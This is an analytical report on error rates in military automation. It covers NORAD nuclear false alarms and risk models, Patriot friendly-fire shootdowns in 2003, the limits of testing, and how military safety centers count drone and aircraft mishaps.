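| March 5, 1980 | Test data | Missile Display |
| March 6, 1980 | Test data | Missile Display |
| March 15, 1980 | Real Soviet launches | Threat Assessment |
| May 28, 1980 | Faulty chip | None |
| June 3, 1980 | Faulty chip | Threat Assessment |
| June 6, 1980 | Faulty chip | Missile Display |

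Six of these episodes, between November 1979 and June 1980, involved test data or the chip, and five of the six led to a conference. If the official total of 147 conferences over possible threats includes all five, they make up about 3 percent of it. Most of the rest presumably began when a sensor detected something real and officers had to work out what it was. So the kind of failure that made NORAD's alarms famous was a small part of its daily problem with ambiguous warnings.

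The 3 percent figure is rough. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that computers and communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of it before June 1980.

The cause of the October 1979 alarm is less certain than the official reports suggest. Hart and Goldwater attributed it to a rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling space object look less probable, that the radar's software should have recognized one, and that the cause might never be known. Investigators may have settled the question in the following year, or they may have come to treat a plausible guess as a finding.

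GAO judged the computer failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, and reported that NORAD had built a separate test facility and added error checks to its messages. But it expected ambiguous sensor data to cause more erroneous indications of launches, as in the other two cases, because nobody can design a system that covers every exception.

### From conference counts to a yearly risk

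Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used counts like these to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles in response to a false alarm. They treat false alarms as a Poisson process, which means that alarms arrive at random, independently of each other, at a constant average rate. If the rate is *x* per year, the chance of at least one alarm in *t* years is:

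P = 1 − e^(−*xt*)

The model uses American figures for 1977 to 1983. There were no Threat Assessment Conferences in four of those years and two in each of the other three, an average of 0.86 a year, which gives a 58 percent chance of at least one in any year. The yearly figures for Missile Display Conferences range from 43 to 255 and average 143. One of them, 78, is the Senate figure for possible threats in 1979, so the model apparently leaves out the routine conferences.

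In a 1978 memo, Odom called the June conference the third of that year, but the model's inputs allow no more than two in any year. Correcting 1978 to three would raise the average to at least 1.0, or to 1.3 if the model's source had recorded none for that year. Odom also wrote in 1979 that calls at this level came two or three times a year. Odom and the model's source may have used different definitions, but the model's count could be too low by a factor of two or three.

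The display conferences also fit a constant rate badly. In a Poisson process averaging 143 events a year, the yearly totals would have a standard deviation of about 12, but the seven recorded totals have one of 81. Something was changing from year to year, possibly the sensors, Soviet launches or the rules for calling a conference. Barrett and colleagues partly allow for this by drawing a yearly rate at random from the seven totals.

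In the model, a false alarm leads to war only if several further steps follow, so the model multiplies the alarm rate by the chance of each step. In calm periods, a Threat Assessment Conference must escalate to a Missile Attack Conference, and a leader must then decide to launch. Neither country has ever launched in response to a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance of a launch from the number of opportunities that passed without one. They start by treating every probability as equally likely, which gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) for something that has happened zero times in *n* opportunities.

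They count one occasion on which a leader explicitly considered launching in a calm period, the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. With one opportunity and no launch, the average chance of a launch comes out at one in three. They have no cases for a crisis, so that average is one in two. These figures mainly reflect the lack of data, and probably few people who study nuclear command would put the calm-period chance as high as one in three.

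In a crisis, war could also start if officers cannot resolve a Missile Display Conference in time and treat it as a serious warning. If resolving one takes *y* minutes on average and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that it remains unresolved is e^(−*w*/*y*). With the model's most likely value for *y*, 3.5 minutes, the chance is 1 percent if leaders have 16 minutes and 75 percent if they have one. In the model, leaders often have almost no time to decide when missiles come from submarines close to the coast. Keeping each country's submarines far from the other's shores would therefore cut the model's median estimate of the yearly risk from 0.9 percent to 0.3 percent.

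The mean estimate of the risk of war from a false alarm is 2 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 percent to 7 percent. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent. The absence of such a war from 1975 to 2012 does little to narrow the interval, because even at 2 percent a year there would be a 47 percent chance of getting through those 37 years without one.

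The conference counts also affect the result less than one would expect, because more harmless alarms are also more evidence that alarms are harmless. Suppose the two countries together had 1.7 Threat Assessment Conferences a year. Over 37 years that makes 63, none of which escalated, so the average chance that the next one escalates is 1 in 65, and the expected number of escalations is 0.026 a year. With twice as many conferences, the chance for each is about half as large and the expected number is 0.027 a year. Barrett and colleagues found that this offset is only partial in their full model. The model also treats the 1995 alarm as having reached the top level when it estimates the chance of a launch, but it appears to assume no escalations when it estimates the chance of escalation. Counting the 1995 alarm there would roughly double the estimate.

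All the calculations assume that American rates from 1977 to 1983 still applied in 2013, and that they applied to Russia too. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. The second is especially doubtful, since Soviet satellites watched for missiles differently from American ones, and sunlight could apparently trigger false alarms in them, as in the Petrov case. The model also assumes that a Threat Assessment Conference normally follows when a second type of sensor confirms the first. But a detection by one radar led to a conference in October 1979, and conferences were called in November 1979 and June 1980 when no sensor had detected anything.

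### Whether the record is reassuring

Brown found the November 1979 alarm reassuring on the whole, because people at every level had used good judgment and the system had corrected its errors before they could spread. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about June 1980 and denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war. The main evidence for this view is that nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference.

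Four conferences without an escalation are, as a sample, weak evidence that escalation is rare. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, they are compatible with a true rate as high as 53 percent, and it would take 59 such conferences to bring that limit below 5 percent. The officers' reasoning during the conferences is better evidence. They dismissed the false attacks of 1979 and 1980 with good reason, because independent sensors showed nothing and a single computer fault could not easily have imitated all of those sensors at once.

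Other officials were more worried. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser on Soviet policy, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them was disturbing. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". By June 1980 Brown was worried too, and told Carter that repeated failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers.

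The argument that the false alarms were dangerous depends mostly on what would have happened if they had come at a worse time. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, as saying that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them could justify a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence would already point toward an attack, so a false alarm from one type of sensor might have been enough to justify such a warning. Scott Sagan raised a similar concern about a false alarm that coincided with a real Soviet missile test. Neither combination occurred in 1979 or 1980, so the successful outcomes are weak evidence of how officers would have handled one.

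The October 1979 alarm supports both sides. It went no further because there was no second radar track, which is how the designers meant the system to work. But a sensor had reported a missile with high confidence, and the duty officer contained the alarm by not making a call that the rules apparently required.

Frequent false alarms could also lead people to ignore a real attack. Brown mentioned this danger to Carter, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have coped if a real attack had followed the stray data of June 3. They noted that confusion had persisted even after everyone agreed that the data were false. Counting false alarms cannot show whether the command posts would have coped, because no real attack has occurred.

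### After the mid-1980s

Official counts stop in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2013 that NORAD had chosen not to release false-alarm rates since then, and they warned against taking this as evidence that the alarms had stopped. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not led to alert measures. An opinion piece on Warrior Maven, a defense website, says that in nearly 40 years of nuclear seminars its writer met nobody who knew of a conference where the president had to consider using a nuclear weapon. This evidence is hearsay, but it is consistent with the rest of the record.

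Records released later mostly cover the period that was already best known. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) contains records from the Carter presidential library about false alarms between 1977 and 1980. In 1981, GAO reported that NORAD planned to replace its warning computers by the late 1980s, so the public counts of false alarms end just before the new computers were due.

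## What tests and combat firings say about air-defense errors

False missile tracks also troubled American Patriot crews during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot crew might have a minute or less to check an alarm, compared with several minutes for NORAD's officers, and unlike those officers, it could fire at whatever it was tracking. The public record shows how often Patriot fired in that war and roughly how many friendly aircraft were flying. That is enough to calculate a failure rate, which is rarely possible for a weapon in combat.

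A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, studied Patriot's performance. The United States sent up to 40 batteries, and four allies sent 22 more. The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the task force counted eight successes and one probable success. The crews let six other missiles go because of where those missiles were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

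The task force called this a substantial success. It also described three friendly-fire incidents, all within two weeks.

### The Tornado

The British Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) puts the shootdown at 11:48 p.m. on March 22, which was 2:48 a.m. on March 23 in Kuwait. The time difference explains two of the three dates that later writers give.

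As the pilot began to descend toward the base, a Patriot battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen instantly.

The British board of inquiry listed eight contributing factors, five of which concerned Patriot or its crew. The software's rules for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a descending jet could fit them, because the designers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than on the ones Iraq had. The Army had trained the crew to react fast and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

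The Tornado's IFF had a fault too, most likely a loss of power that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had checked it before takeoff, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The Patriot battery could have challenged the jet with simpler, unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded them.

The American inquiry had a different emphasis. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder. Both inquiries may be accurate, but someone who read only the American summary could reasonably classify the case as an equipment failure on a British jet.

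### The F-16 and the F/A-18

A day or two later, an F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy system and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value* dates the strike to March 24, and CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* to March 25.

Hawley explains that commanders had meanwhile told batteries to keep their launchers on standby as a safeguard. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a chance for a second look.

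Just after midnight on April 2, a ballistic missile track appeared on the screens of a battalion in central Iraq. The television reporter Robert Riggs had traveled with Echo, one of its batteries, but left before that night. He reconstructed the event from unnamed Army sources in *Blue On Blue* (2004). The track looked more convincing than earlier false ones. Several batteries seemed to confirm it, and it was predicted to hit Echo's own position. An officer at the battalion command post ordered Echo to bring its launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Two missiles launched and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a Navy F/A-18.

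Sources disagree about whether a person decided to fire. Hawley describes an automatic launch that the officer did not intend. According to Central Command's summary, reported in a news article in the AI Incident Database, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. Brookings cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works for the Navy, in which the operator approved the computer's recommendation without checking it independently. Hawley's account is probably the best of the three, because his team had read the inquiry documents and talked to people who knew the system, and because it explains the mechanism in detail. But it would be risky to cite this case as proof that a machine fired on its own.

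It is also unclear what the radar detected. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Ten years later, Hawley wrote that the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference between radars. In this later account, the interceptor flew toward a nonexistent missile, switched on its seeker, and detected the F/A-18. Stricter rules for telling jets from missiles might prevent misclassification, but they would do less to prevent errors caused by false tracks.

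Better records might have settled these questions. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, and the Defense Science Board's task force complained that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. American Patriot units also lacked recordings in the 1991 Gulf War.

Riggs's sources also described two near misses. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed White's flight leader as a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than Echo and used it to examine the track. The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with its headquarters. The battery had authority to fire, but its officers held back because they no longer trusted the system. Both stories rest on unnamed sources, and neither would appear in a count of shootdowns.

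### Thousands of friendly flights for every missile

Patriot's designers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles. Accidentally shooting down something harmless would have mattered little in the opening minutes of a nuclear war, but Patriot used the same logic in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The task force counted about 41,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) and nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days. If Patriot had shown a missile symbol for just one friendly sortie in 1,000, it would have produced about 41 false symbols and nine true ones, and a crew that believed a missile symbol would have been wrong about four times out of five. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but the calculation shows how a system that rarely errs can still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm.

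Hawley describes a culture in which crews had instead learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question, encouraged by Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991. That success was doubtful. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot's performance in that war, told CBS News that the best evidence supported two to four intercepts in 44 attempts. Many interceptors had exploded in the sky, which looked like a hit from the ground.

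The task force wanted operators to have more control. It also blamed the encrypted form of IFF, which had performed very badly, and poor links between air-defense units. Hawley agreed that operators needed more control but cautioned against blaming the crews too much, who had done what the Army trained them to do.

### One war, several failure rates

The gap between Hawley's error rate of 18 percent and the 25 percent in *Machine Failing* seems to come from the F-16 episode. Hawley's rate is two failures in 11 engagements, since American crews fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* counts three failures in 12, and the twelfth "engagement" is apparently the F-16 episode. Dropping that episode only from the failures gives 17 percent, which is also defensible, but Hawley's figure is probably the best because the episode should then be dropped from the engagements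 too.

These percentages are very uncertain because the counts behind them are small. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true error rates that fit the data reasonably well. A system with a true rate at the bottom of the range would have only a 2.5 percent chance of making at least as many errors as Patriot did, and one at the top would have a 2.5 percent chance of making that many or fewer.

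| Errors | Exposure | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 friendly-fire incidents | 12 engagements | 25% | 5.5% to 57% |
| 2 shootdowns | 12 engagements | 17% | 2.1% to 48% |
| 2 shootdowns | 11 engagements | 18% | 2.3% to 52% |
| 2 shootdowns | 41,404 sorties | 1 in 20,700 | 1 in 171,000 to 1 in 5,700 |

The difference between 17, 18 and 25 percent therefore matters much less than it seems to, because the data are consistent with both a weapon that errs in one engagement out of 40 and one that errs in half of them. Even these intervals are too narrow, since they treat the engagements as independent events with the same risk. But the same software faults affected many batteries, and commanders changed the procedures after the first shootdown.

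The sortie count comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), which covers March 19 to April 18 and leaves out special operations flights and Army helicopters. Even with this far larger denominator, the top of the interval is still about 30 times the bottom, because there were only two shootdowns.

A sortie is also a crude measure of exposure. The total includes thousands of tanker and transport flights, many of which probably never came near a battery. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defense, so flights in the second half of the period faced little risk. If sorties were spread evenly over the 30 days, about 19,000 took place before White's death, and counting only those doubles the rate to roughly 1 in 10,000.

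For a pilot, the rate per sortie matters most. White was on his 14th mission of the war, and at 1 in 20,700 per sortie, 14 missions carry a risk of about 1 in 1,500. That is small by the standards of war, but Patriot shot down two coalition airplanes, while Iraqi fire destroyed only one, an A-10, along with six attack helicopters.

The error rate per engagement depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, its error rate would have been 2 percent. If Iraq had fired none, it would have been 100 percent. Patriot would have been equally dangerous to friendly aircraft in all three cases. Someone who applies the 18 percent rate to a future conflict is assuming, probably without noticing, that the enemy will fire about as many missiles per friendly flight as Iraq did.

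The task force estimated that Patriot radars had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, which puts the error rate at around one in a million. The best argument in Patriot's defense is that almost any system would make a few mistakes with so much exposure. But that rate counts only the errors that ended in a shootdown. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, and CBS News says the computers usually corrected them on their own. If these reports are right, false tracks were common, and wrongful firings were rare mainly because the false tracks were usually caught first.

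Taking away Patriot's authority to fire made pilots safer, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a battery to wait for permission. Iraq happened not to launch any more of these missiles at defended areas. As a later compromise, the Army's manual requires crews to engage aircraft in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so this rule alone would not have saved it.

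### What a run of clean tests can prove

Testers can run many more trials than a short war provides, and they know what each target really is. But proving that an error is rare takes a surprising number of trials. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate that still fits the result at 95 percent confidence is the *p* for which:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For large *n*, the upper limit is close to 3/*n*. The same calculation gave an upper limit of 53 percent for the four Threat Assessment Conferences that did not escalate.

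After 20 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 14 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. To show that a new version of Patriot is no more dangerous per friendly sortie than the 2003 version, testers would need about 62,000 friendly flights without a mistaken shootdown, more than coalition air forces flew in the whole month of the 2003 campaign. Even Patriot's record of nine successes in nine attempts against Iraqi missiles is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 28 percent.

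The trials must also be independent. If the same jet flies past the same battery ten times in an afternoon, with the same crew and software, the passes provide much less information than ten separate encounters. Software updates raise a similar problem. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that a user test of new Patriot software began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013 with a second round of regression tests, which check that changes have not broken anything. Combining trials from before and after a software change assumes that the change did not affect the risk.

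Tests are much better at finding common errors than at ruling out rare ones. If a fault appears in one of every ten encounters under certain conditions, 20 trials under those conditions have an 88 percent chance of revealing it. Patriot's trouble with friendly aircraft was apparently a common fault of this kind.

### What testers had already seen

Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that in trials with real planes and soldiers at the controls, Patriot crews would have shot down friendly planes if their missiles had been live. A 1996 Pentagon report described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests from the early 1990s. The military also confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, including one in which a Patriot with simulated missiles would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s.

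Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army acknowledged in a briefing that exercises and tests had already shown Patriot to be unreliable at identifying aircraft. In the same briefing, the Army recommended operating the system manually and avoiding batteries that had to act on their own. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

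In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned about the dangers of automating air defense. A member of the team that investigated the shootdowns later told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The compliment is Hawley's own recollection, but the test results make it believable. Hawley also says that specialists can predict quite well what kinds of errors people and automated systems will make together, but are very poor at predicting how many or when.

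Testers repeatedly caught the problem behind the 2003 shootdowns, so the shootdowns are a poor example of a rare failure that testing could not have caught. The Army still went to war without a good solution because, Coyle thought, hitting targets had a higher priority. The exercises would also have been a better guide to the danger than the combat record at the time, since Patriot had fired at no friendly aircraft in 1991, although Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls.

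The exercises cannot provide a combat failure rate. None of these public accounts gives the number of friendly aircraft that flew past the batteries, so the exercises, like a list of disasters, lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

### How tests differ from combat

A test may be easier than combat because its organizers leave out whatever makes combat confusing. In 1988, for example, GAO criticized the predictable sea trials of Aegis. According to *Machine Failing*, crews could tell that an attack was about to begin when aircraft left the test area. GAO also found that the version of Aegis that engineers tested on land differed from the one that went to sea. *Newsweek* later reported that the Navy could not risk a failure in the sea trials because it feared that Congress would stop paying for Aegis. This suggests that the Navy had little reason to make the trials hard, though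 it doesn't prove that the Navy made them easy on purpose.

A crew that knows an attack is coming is also more alert than one in the middle of a long shift. The general who asked Hawley to study the shootdowns described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Even if a two-hour trial includes the panic, it can't reproduce the many hours of boredom before it.

Patriot's false tracks were particularly hard to reproduce. They seem to have come from several radars operating close together, but in one operational test the Army had only one suitable simulator and could test only one battery at a time. In Kuwait, even as false tracks appeared on the screens, Raytheon's trainer told Riggs's hosts that the system could not recreate them for practice. Later tests did produce errors like those of 2003. Hawley wrote in 2017 that this happened especially when events departed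 from the script and operators faced something new. Tests that follow the script closely will therefore tend to make a system look safer than it is.

The mix of easy and hard cases can change a weapon's failure rate even if the weapon behaves the same way. Suppose that a battery mistakes 1 in 10,000 aircraft for a missile when their IFF works, and 1 in 100 when it doesn't. Testers who use only aircraft with working IFF will measure a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the IFF fails on 5 percent of aircraft in a war, the overall rate becomes about 1 in 1,700, six times as high. These numbers are invented, but such a test would also leave out cases like the Tornado, whose transponder was silent.

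Tests can also be harder than combat. Good testers choose difficult situations, and a crew with simulated missiles knows that nobody will die if it fires too soon. Echo's crew held its fire against 15 apparent missiles the day after it killed a pilot, and no exercise could have made it so cautious. A simulated shootdown is good evidence that the system can misidentify a plane and that a crew may believe the system, but weaker evidence of how often a crew would fire in combat.

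### Unreliable weapons and dangerous ones

The broadest public evidence from weapons testing concerns reliability, the chance that a system will work for a given time without breaking down. *Reliability Growth*, a 2015 study by the National Research Council, found that a high percentage of US defense systems fail to meet their reliability requirements.

That finding matters for budgets and for soldiers who depend on the equipment, but it provides little information about wrong military actions. A launcher that will not start cannot shoot down a friendly jet. A weapon can also be both reliable and dangerous. The Defense Science Board's task force wrote that the Patriot battalions "operated reliably" in 2003 and that the interceptors worked well. The missiles that killed three friendly airmen also worked well, in that they hit what they flew toward.

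Breakdowns can still lead to dangerous actions when the broken part is a safeguard, as with the Tornado's IFF and the failing data link on the USS Gettysburg. Assessing this risk from test results would require knowing which component failed, what the system did next, and whether anyone noticed. The percentage of programs that missed a reliability threshold does not separate these failures from flat batteries and leaking pumps.

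DOT&E is best placed to publish that kind of detail because it reports to Congress independently of the people who buy the weapons. It has never published everything, though. In the mid-2000s, it put the details of Patriot's missile-intercept tests in a classified report. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its government staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. With half the staff, it will presumably have to observe fewer tests or examine each one less closely. Measuring how much the office has left out of its public reports since then would require comparing its coverage of the same weapons before and after the cuts, including whether it still reports errors that crews caught in time.

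## What military safety centers count

US military safety centers publish a good measure of exposure every year, which is rarely available for tests and short wars. Each service has a center that collects reports of mishaps, the military's term for unplanned events that cause injury or damage. For aircraft, the center divides the number of mishaps by the hours flown. Lists of famous incidents cannot supply such a rate, but the centers' published figures contain very little information about automation.

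### How a crash becomes a statistic

On August 31, 2025, an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, was flying a 19-hour mission in the Middle East when its engine failed. Task & Purpose reports that the crew, at a base in South Dakota, tried for more than seven minutes to save it. The pilot then glided the drone for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing that buckled the landing gear, and US forces destroyed it on the ground.

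A unit that has such an accident reports it to its service. Under the Department of Defense instruction *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, last amended in 2019), officials first confirm that the event was a mishap and then assign it a class. The services must send new or updated data to a central Pentagon system within five working days.

The class depends on the worst injury or the cost of the damage, whichever is more serious:

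| Class | Damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital |
| C | $60,000 to $600,000 | At least one day away from work |
| D | $25,000 to $60,000 | A lesser injury that still has to be recorded |

The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation* valued the lost Reaper at $23.6 million, which puts it in Class A with plenty to spare.

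Investigators then look for the cause, often in two separate inquiries. A safety investigation is meant to prevent a repeat, so the military can promise witnesses confidentiality and keeps much of the result private. A legal investigation produces a public report. According to the public report on the Reaper, a damaged wire in the fuel system caused the crash, which happened on the drone's first flight after a complete engine change. The press had not reported the crash until that report came out.

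The service reduces the explanation to a category for its statistics. Air Force Safety (2003) sorted the worst flight mishaps into three categories: operations, logistics and maintenance, and miscellaneous. The damaged wire would fall under logistics and maintenance.

The mishap rate is the number of Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) reported four Class A mishaps for the Reaper in 292,000 flight hours in fiscal 2017, or about 1.4 per 100,000.

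### The same year with different answers

The services decide which mishaps to count in their rates, and the choice can reverse a trend. Naval Safety Command (2026) compares the fiscal year through June 9, 2026 with the same period a year earlier. The Class A rate for all Navy aircraft accidents, in the air or on the ground, crewed or uncrewed, rose from 1.74 to 2.41, while the rate for crewed aircraft in flight fell from 1.55 to 1.20. The trends differ because the broader count includes three ground accidents and three drone losses in the 2026 period, but only one ground accident in the earlier one.

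The Air Force draws a similar line. Only in-flight mishaps count toward its rate, and it labels those on the ground "non-rate producing".

Safety centers also revise their counts for past years. In November 2025, Naval Safety Command (2025) reported 14 Class A aviation mishaps for the fiscal year that had just ended and eight for the year before. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* described this as a near doubling. By June 2026 the figures had changed to 12 and nine, which reduced the increase from 75 percent to 33 percent. The figures appear to cover only the Navy. The Marine Corps has its own series, with five mishaps in 2025 and three in 2024. A new repair estimate or a change of classification can lead to a revision, but the published charts don't include the reason for this one.

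The newest complete totals for the armed forces as a whole come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026), which added up the services' figures. It counted 54 Class A aviation mishaps in fiscal 2024, the most since 2018, and 39 in 2025, the fewest since 2021. Toropin and Kessler's *Recent data shows significant spike in US military aircraft accidents* used figures the Pentagon gave Senator Elizabeth Warren to calculate that the rate of severe accidents rose 55 percent between 2020 and 2024. The 2024 data covered only ten months, according to PBS's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024*.

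### What falls below the threshold or outside the rules

The cost thresholds have risen twice since 2009. That October, a Department of Defense memo, *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009), doubled the Class A threshold from $1 million to $2 million. The current threshold of $2.5 million dates from fiscal 2020. An accident that did $2.2 million of damage to an engine was Class A in 2018 but would have been Class B two years later. Between changes, but in the opposite direction, inflation raises repair costs each year, so the same damage eventually reaches the threshold.

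The loss of a cheap drone is usually not counted as Class A. A destroyed aircraft is automatically Class A unless it is a drone in the Pentagon's three lightest groups, which weigh up to 1,320 pounds. Crashes of those drones are classified by cost. Destroying a $500,000 drone is Class C, destroying a $50,000 drone is Class D, and the loss of a $10,000 drone falls below the scale, even if a software fault caused it. As armed forces buy more small drones with more automation aboard, a growing share of automation failures could happen in aircraft that the headline rate leaves out.

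The rules also exempt damage from direct enemy action. This makes sense for an accident-prevention program, but it means the statistics don't cover all losses. By late May 2026 the Air Force had recorded 11 Class A mishaps for the fiscal year, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 14 aircraft destroyed and links that number to the war with Iran. Some mishaps destroy two aircraft and many destroy none, but the figures most likely differ because the larger one includes combat losses.

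It is sometimes hard to tell whether a loss should count as a mishap. On April 9, 2026, a Navy MQ-4C Triton, a surveillance drone, vanished from flight-tracking websites over the Persian Gulf. TWZ's *Navy MQ-4C Triton Surveillance Drone Crash In The Middle East Finally Confirmed* (2026) reports that the Navy later confirmed a crash and described it as a mishap, though the circumstances remained unknown. If investigators find that hostile fire or jamming brought the drone down, it might have to be removed from the count. A single drone matters because the Navy recorded only five Class A mishaps involving drones in the ten fiscal years before 2026, and three in the first eight months or so of that year.

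Today's rules fit the famous automation failures badly. The McCain collision is a Class A ship mishap. The 28 soldiers at Dhahran died in an enemy missile strike, so Patriot's failure to track the missile would probably not be counted. The Vincennes case involved no loss of American aircraft, so it would not affect a rate based on American flying. Neither would the loss of the Tornado, which was British. The Navy F/A-18 that a Patriot destroyed in 2003 is an American loss, but whether it is counted depends on how the Navy treats friendly fire. NORAD's false alarms caused no injuries or damage.

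### Drones beside crewed aircraft

Drones have a worse safety record than crewed aircraft, though the gap has narrowed since drones entered service. The earlier rates below come from Air Force data reported in a 2014 Washington Post investigation. The overall rates for fiscal 2023 come from Air Force Times' *Air Force’s costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024).

| Aircraft | Period | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
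|---|---|---|
| MQ-1 Predator | First dozen years | 13.7 |
| MQ-1 Predator | 2009 to about 2014 | 4.79 |
| MQ-9 Reaper | Five years to about 2014 | 3.17 |
| F-16, a crewed fighter | Five years to about 2014 | 1.96 |
| MQ-9 Reaper | Fiscal 2017 | 1.4 |
| All Air Force drones | Fiscal 2023 | 2.91 |
| All crewed Air Force aircraft | Fiscal 2023 | 1.18 |

The RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance aircraft, is the third of the Air Force's main large drones. Air Force Times found that after a high rate of Class A mishaps in its first years, it had only one between fiscal 2012 and early 2018.

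A lifetime accident rate mixes these periods. The Predator, which the Air Force retired in 2018, had many of its accidents while crews were still learning to fly it. Its lifetime rate would be a poor forecast of the accident rate for a mature drone, but it might be a good one for a new drone with inexperienced crews.

The recent rates are also less precise than they look. With four mishaps in 292,000 hours, the Reaper's 2017 rate has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 3.5 per 100,000 hours. A later Air Force Safety Center sheet lists six mishaps for that year, perhaps because of a revision or a broader definition. That raises the rate to 2.1, still well within the interval.

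Price affects the comparison too. Suppose a rough landing does damage worth 40 percent of a drone's value. That would be a $1.6 million Class B mishap for a Predator, which cost about $4 million, but a Class A mishap of more than $9 million for a Reaper like the one lost in 2025. The more expensive drone will look more dangerous even if the two land equally badly.

Rates per flight hour also favor aircraft that fly long missions. Landing is one of the riskiest parts of a flight, and a drone on 19-hour missions lands far less often per hour than a fighter on two-hour ones. If those lengths were typical, the 2023 rates would mean one Class A mishap in about 1,800 drone flights and one in about 42,000 crewed flights. The drone rate would then be more than 20 times the crewed rate per flight, compared with two and a half times per hour. The lengths are only illustrative (bombers and transports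 fly much longer than two hours), but a per-flight rate would be more useful for studying automated landing.

None of this shows that automation makes drones crash. A drone has fewer backup systems than a crewed aircraft, its pilot cannot feel a vibration or smell smoke, and a commander may reasonably take risks with it that would be unacceptable with people aboard.

### How The Washington Post counted more than 400 crashes

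Post reporter Craig Whitlock used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain more than 50,000 pages of accident investigations and other records. The newspaper used these to count 418 major accidents involving large military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013, of which 194 were Class A and 224 were Class B.

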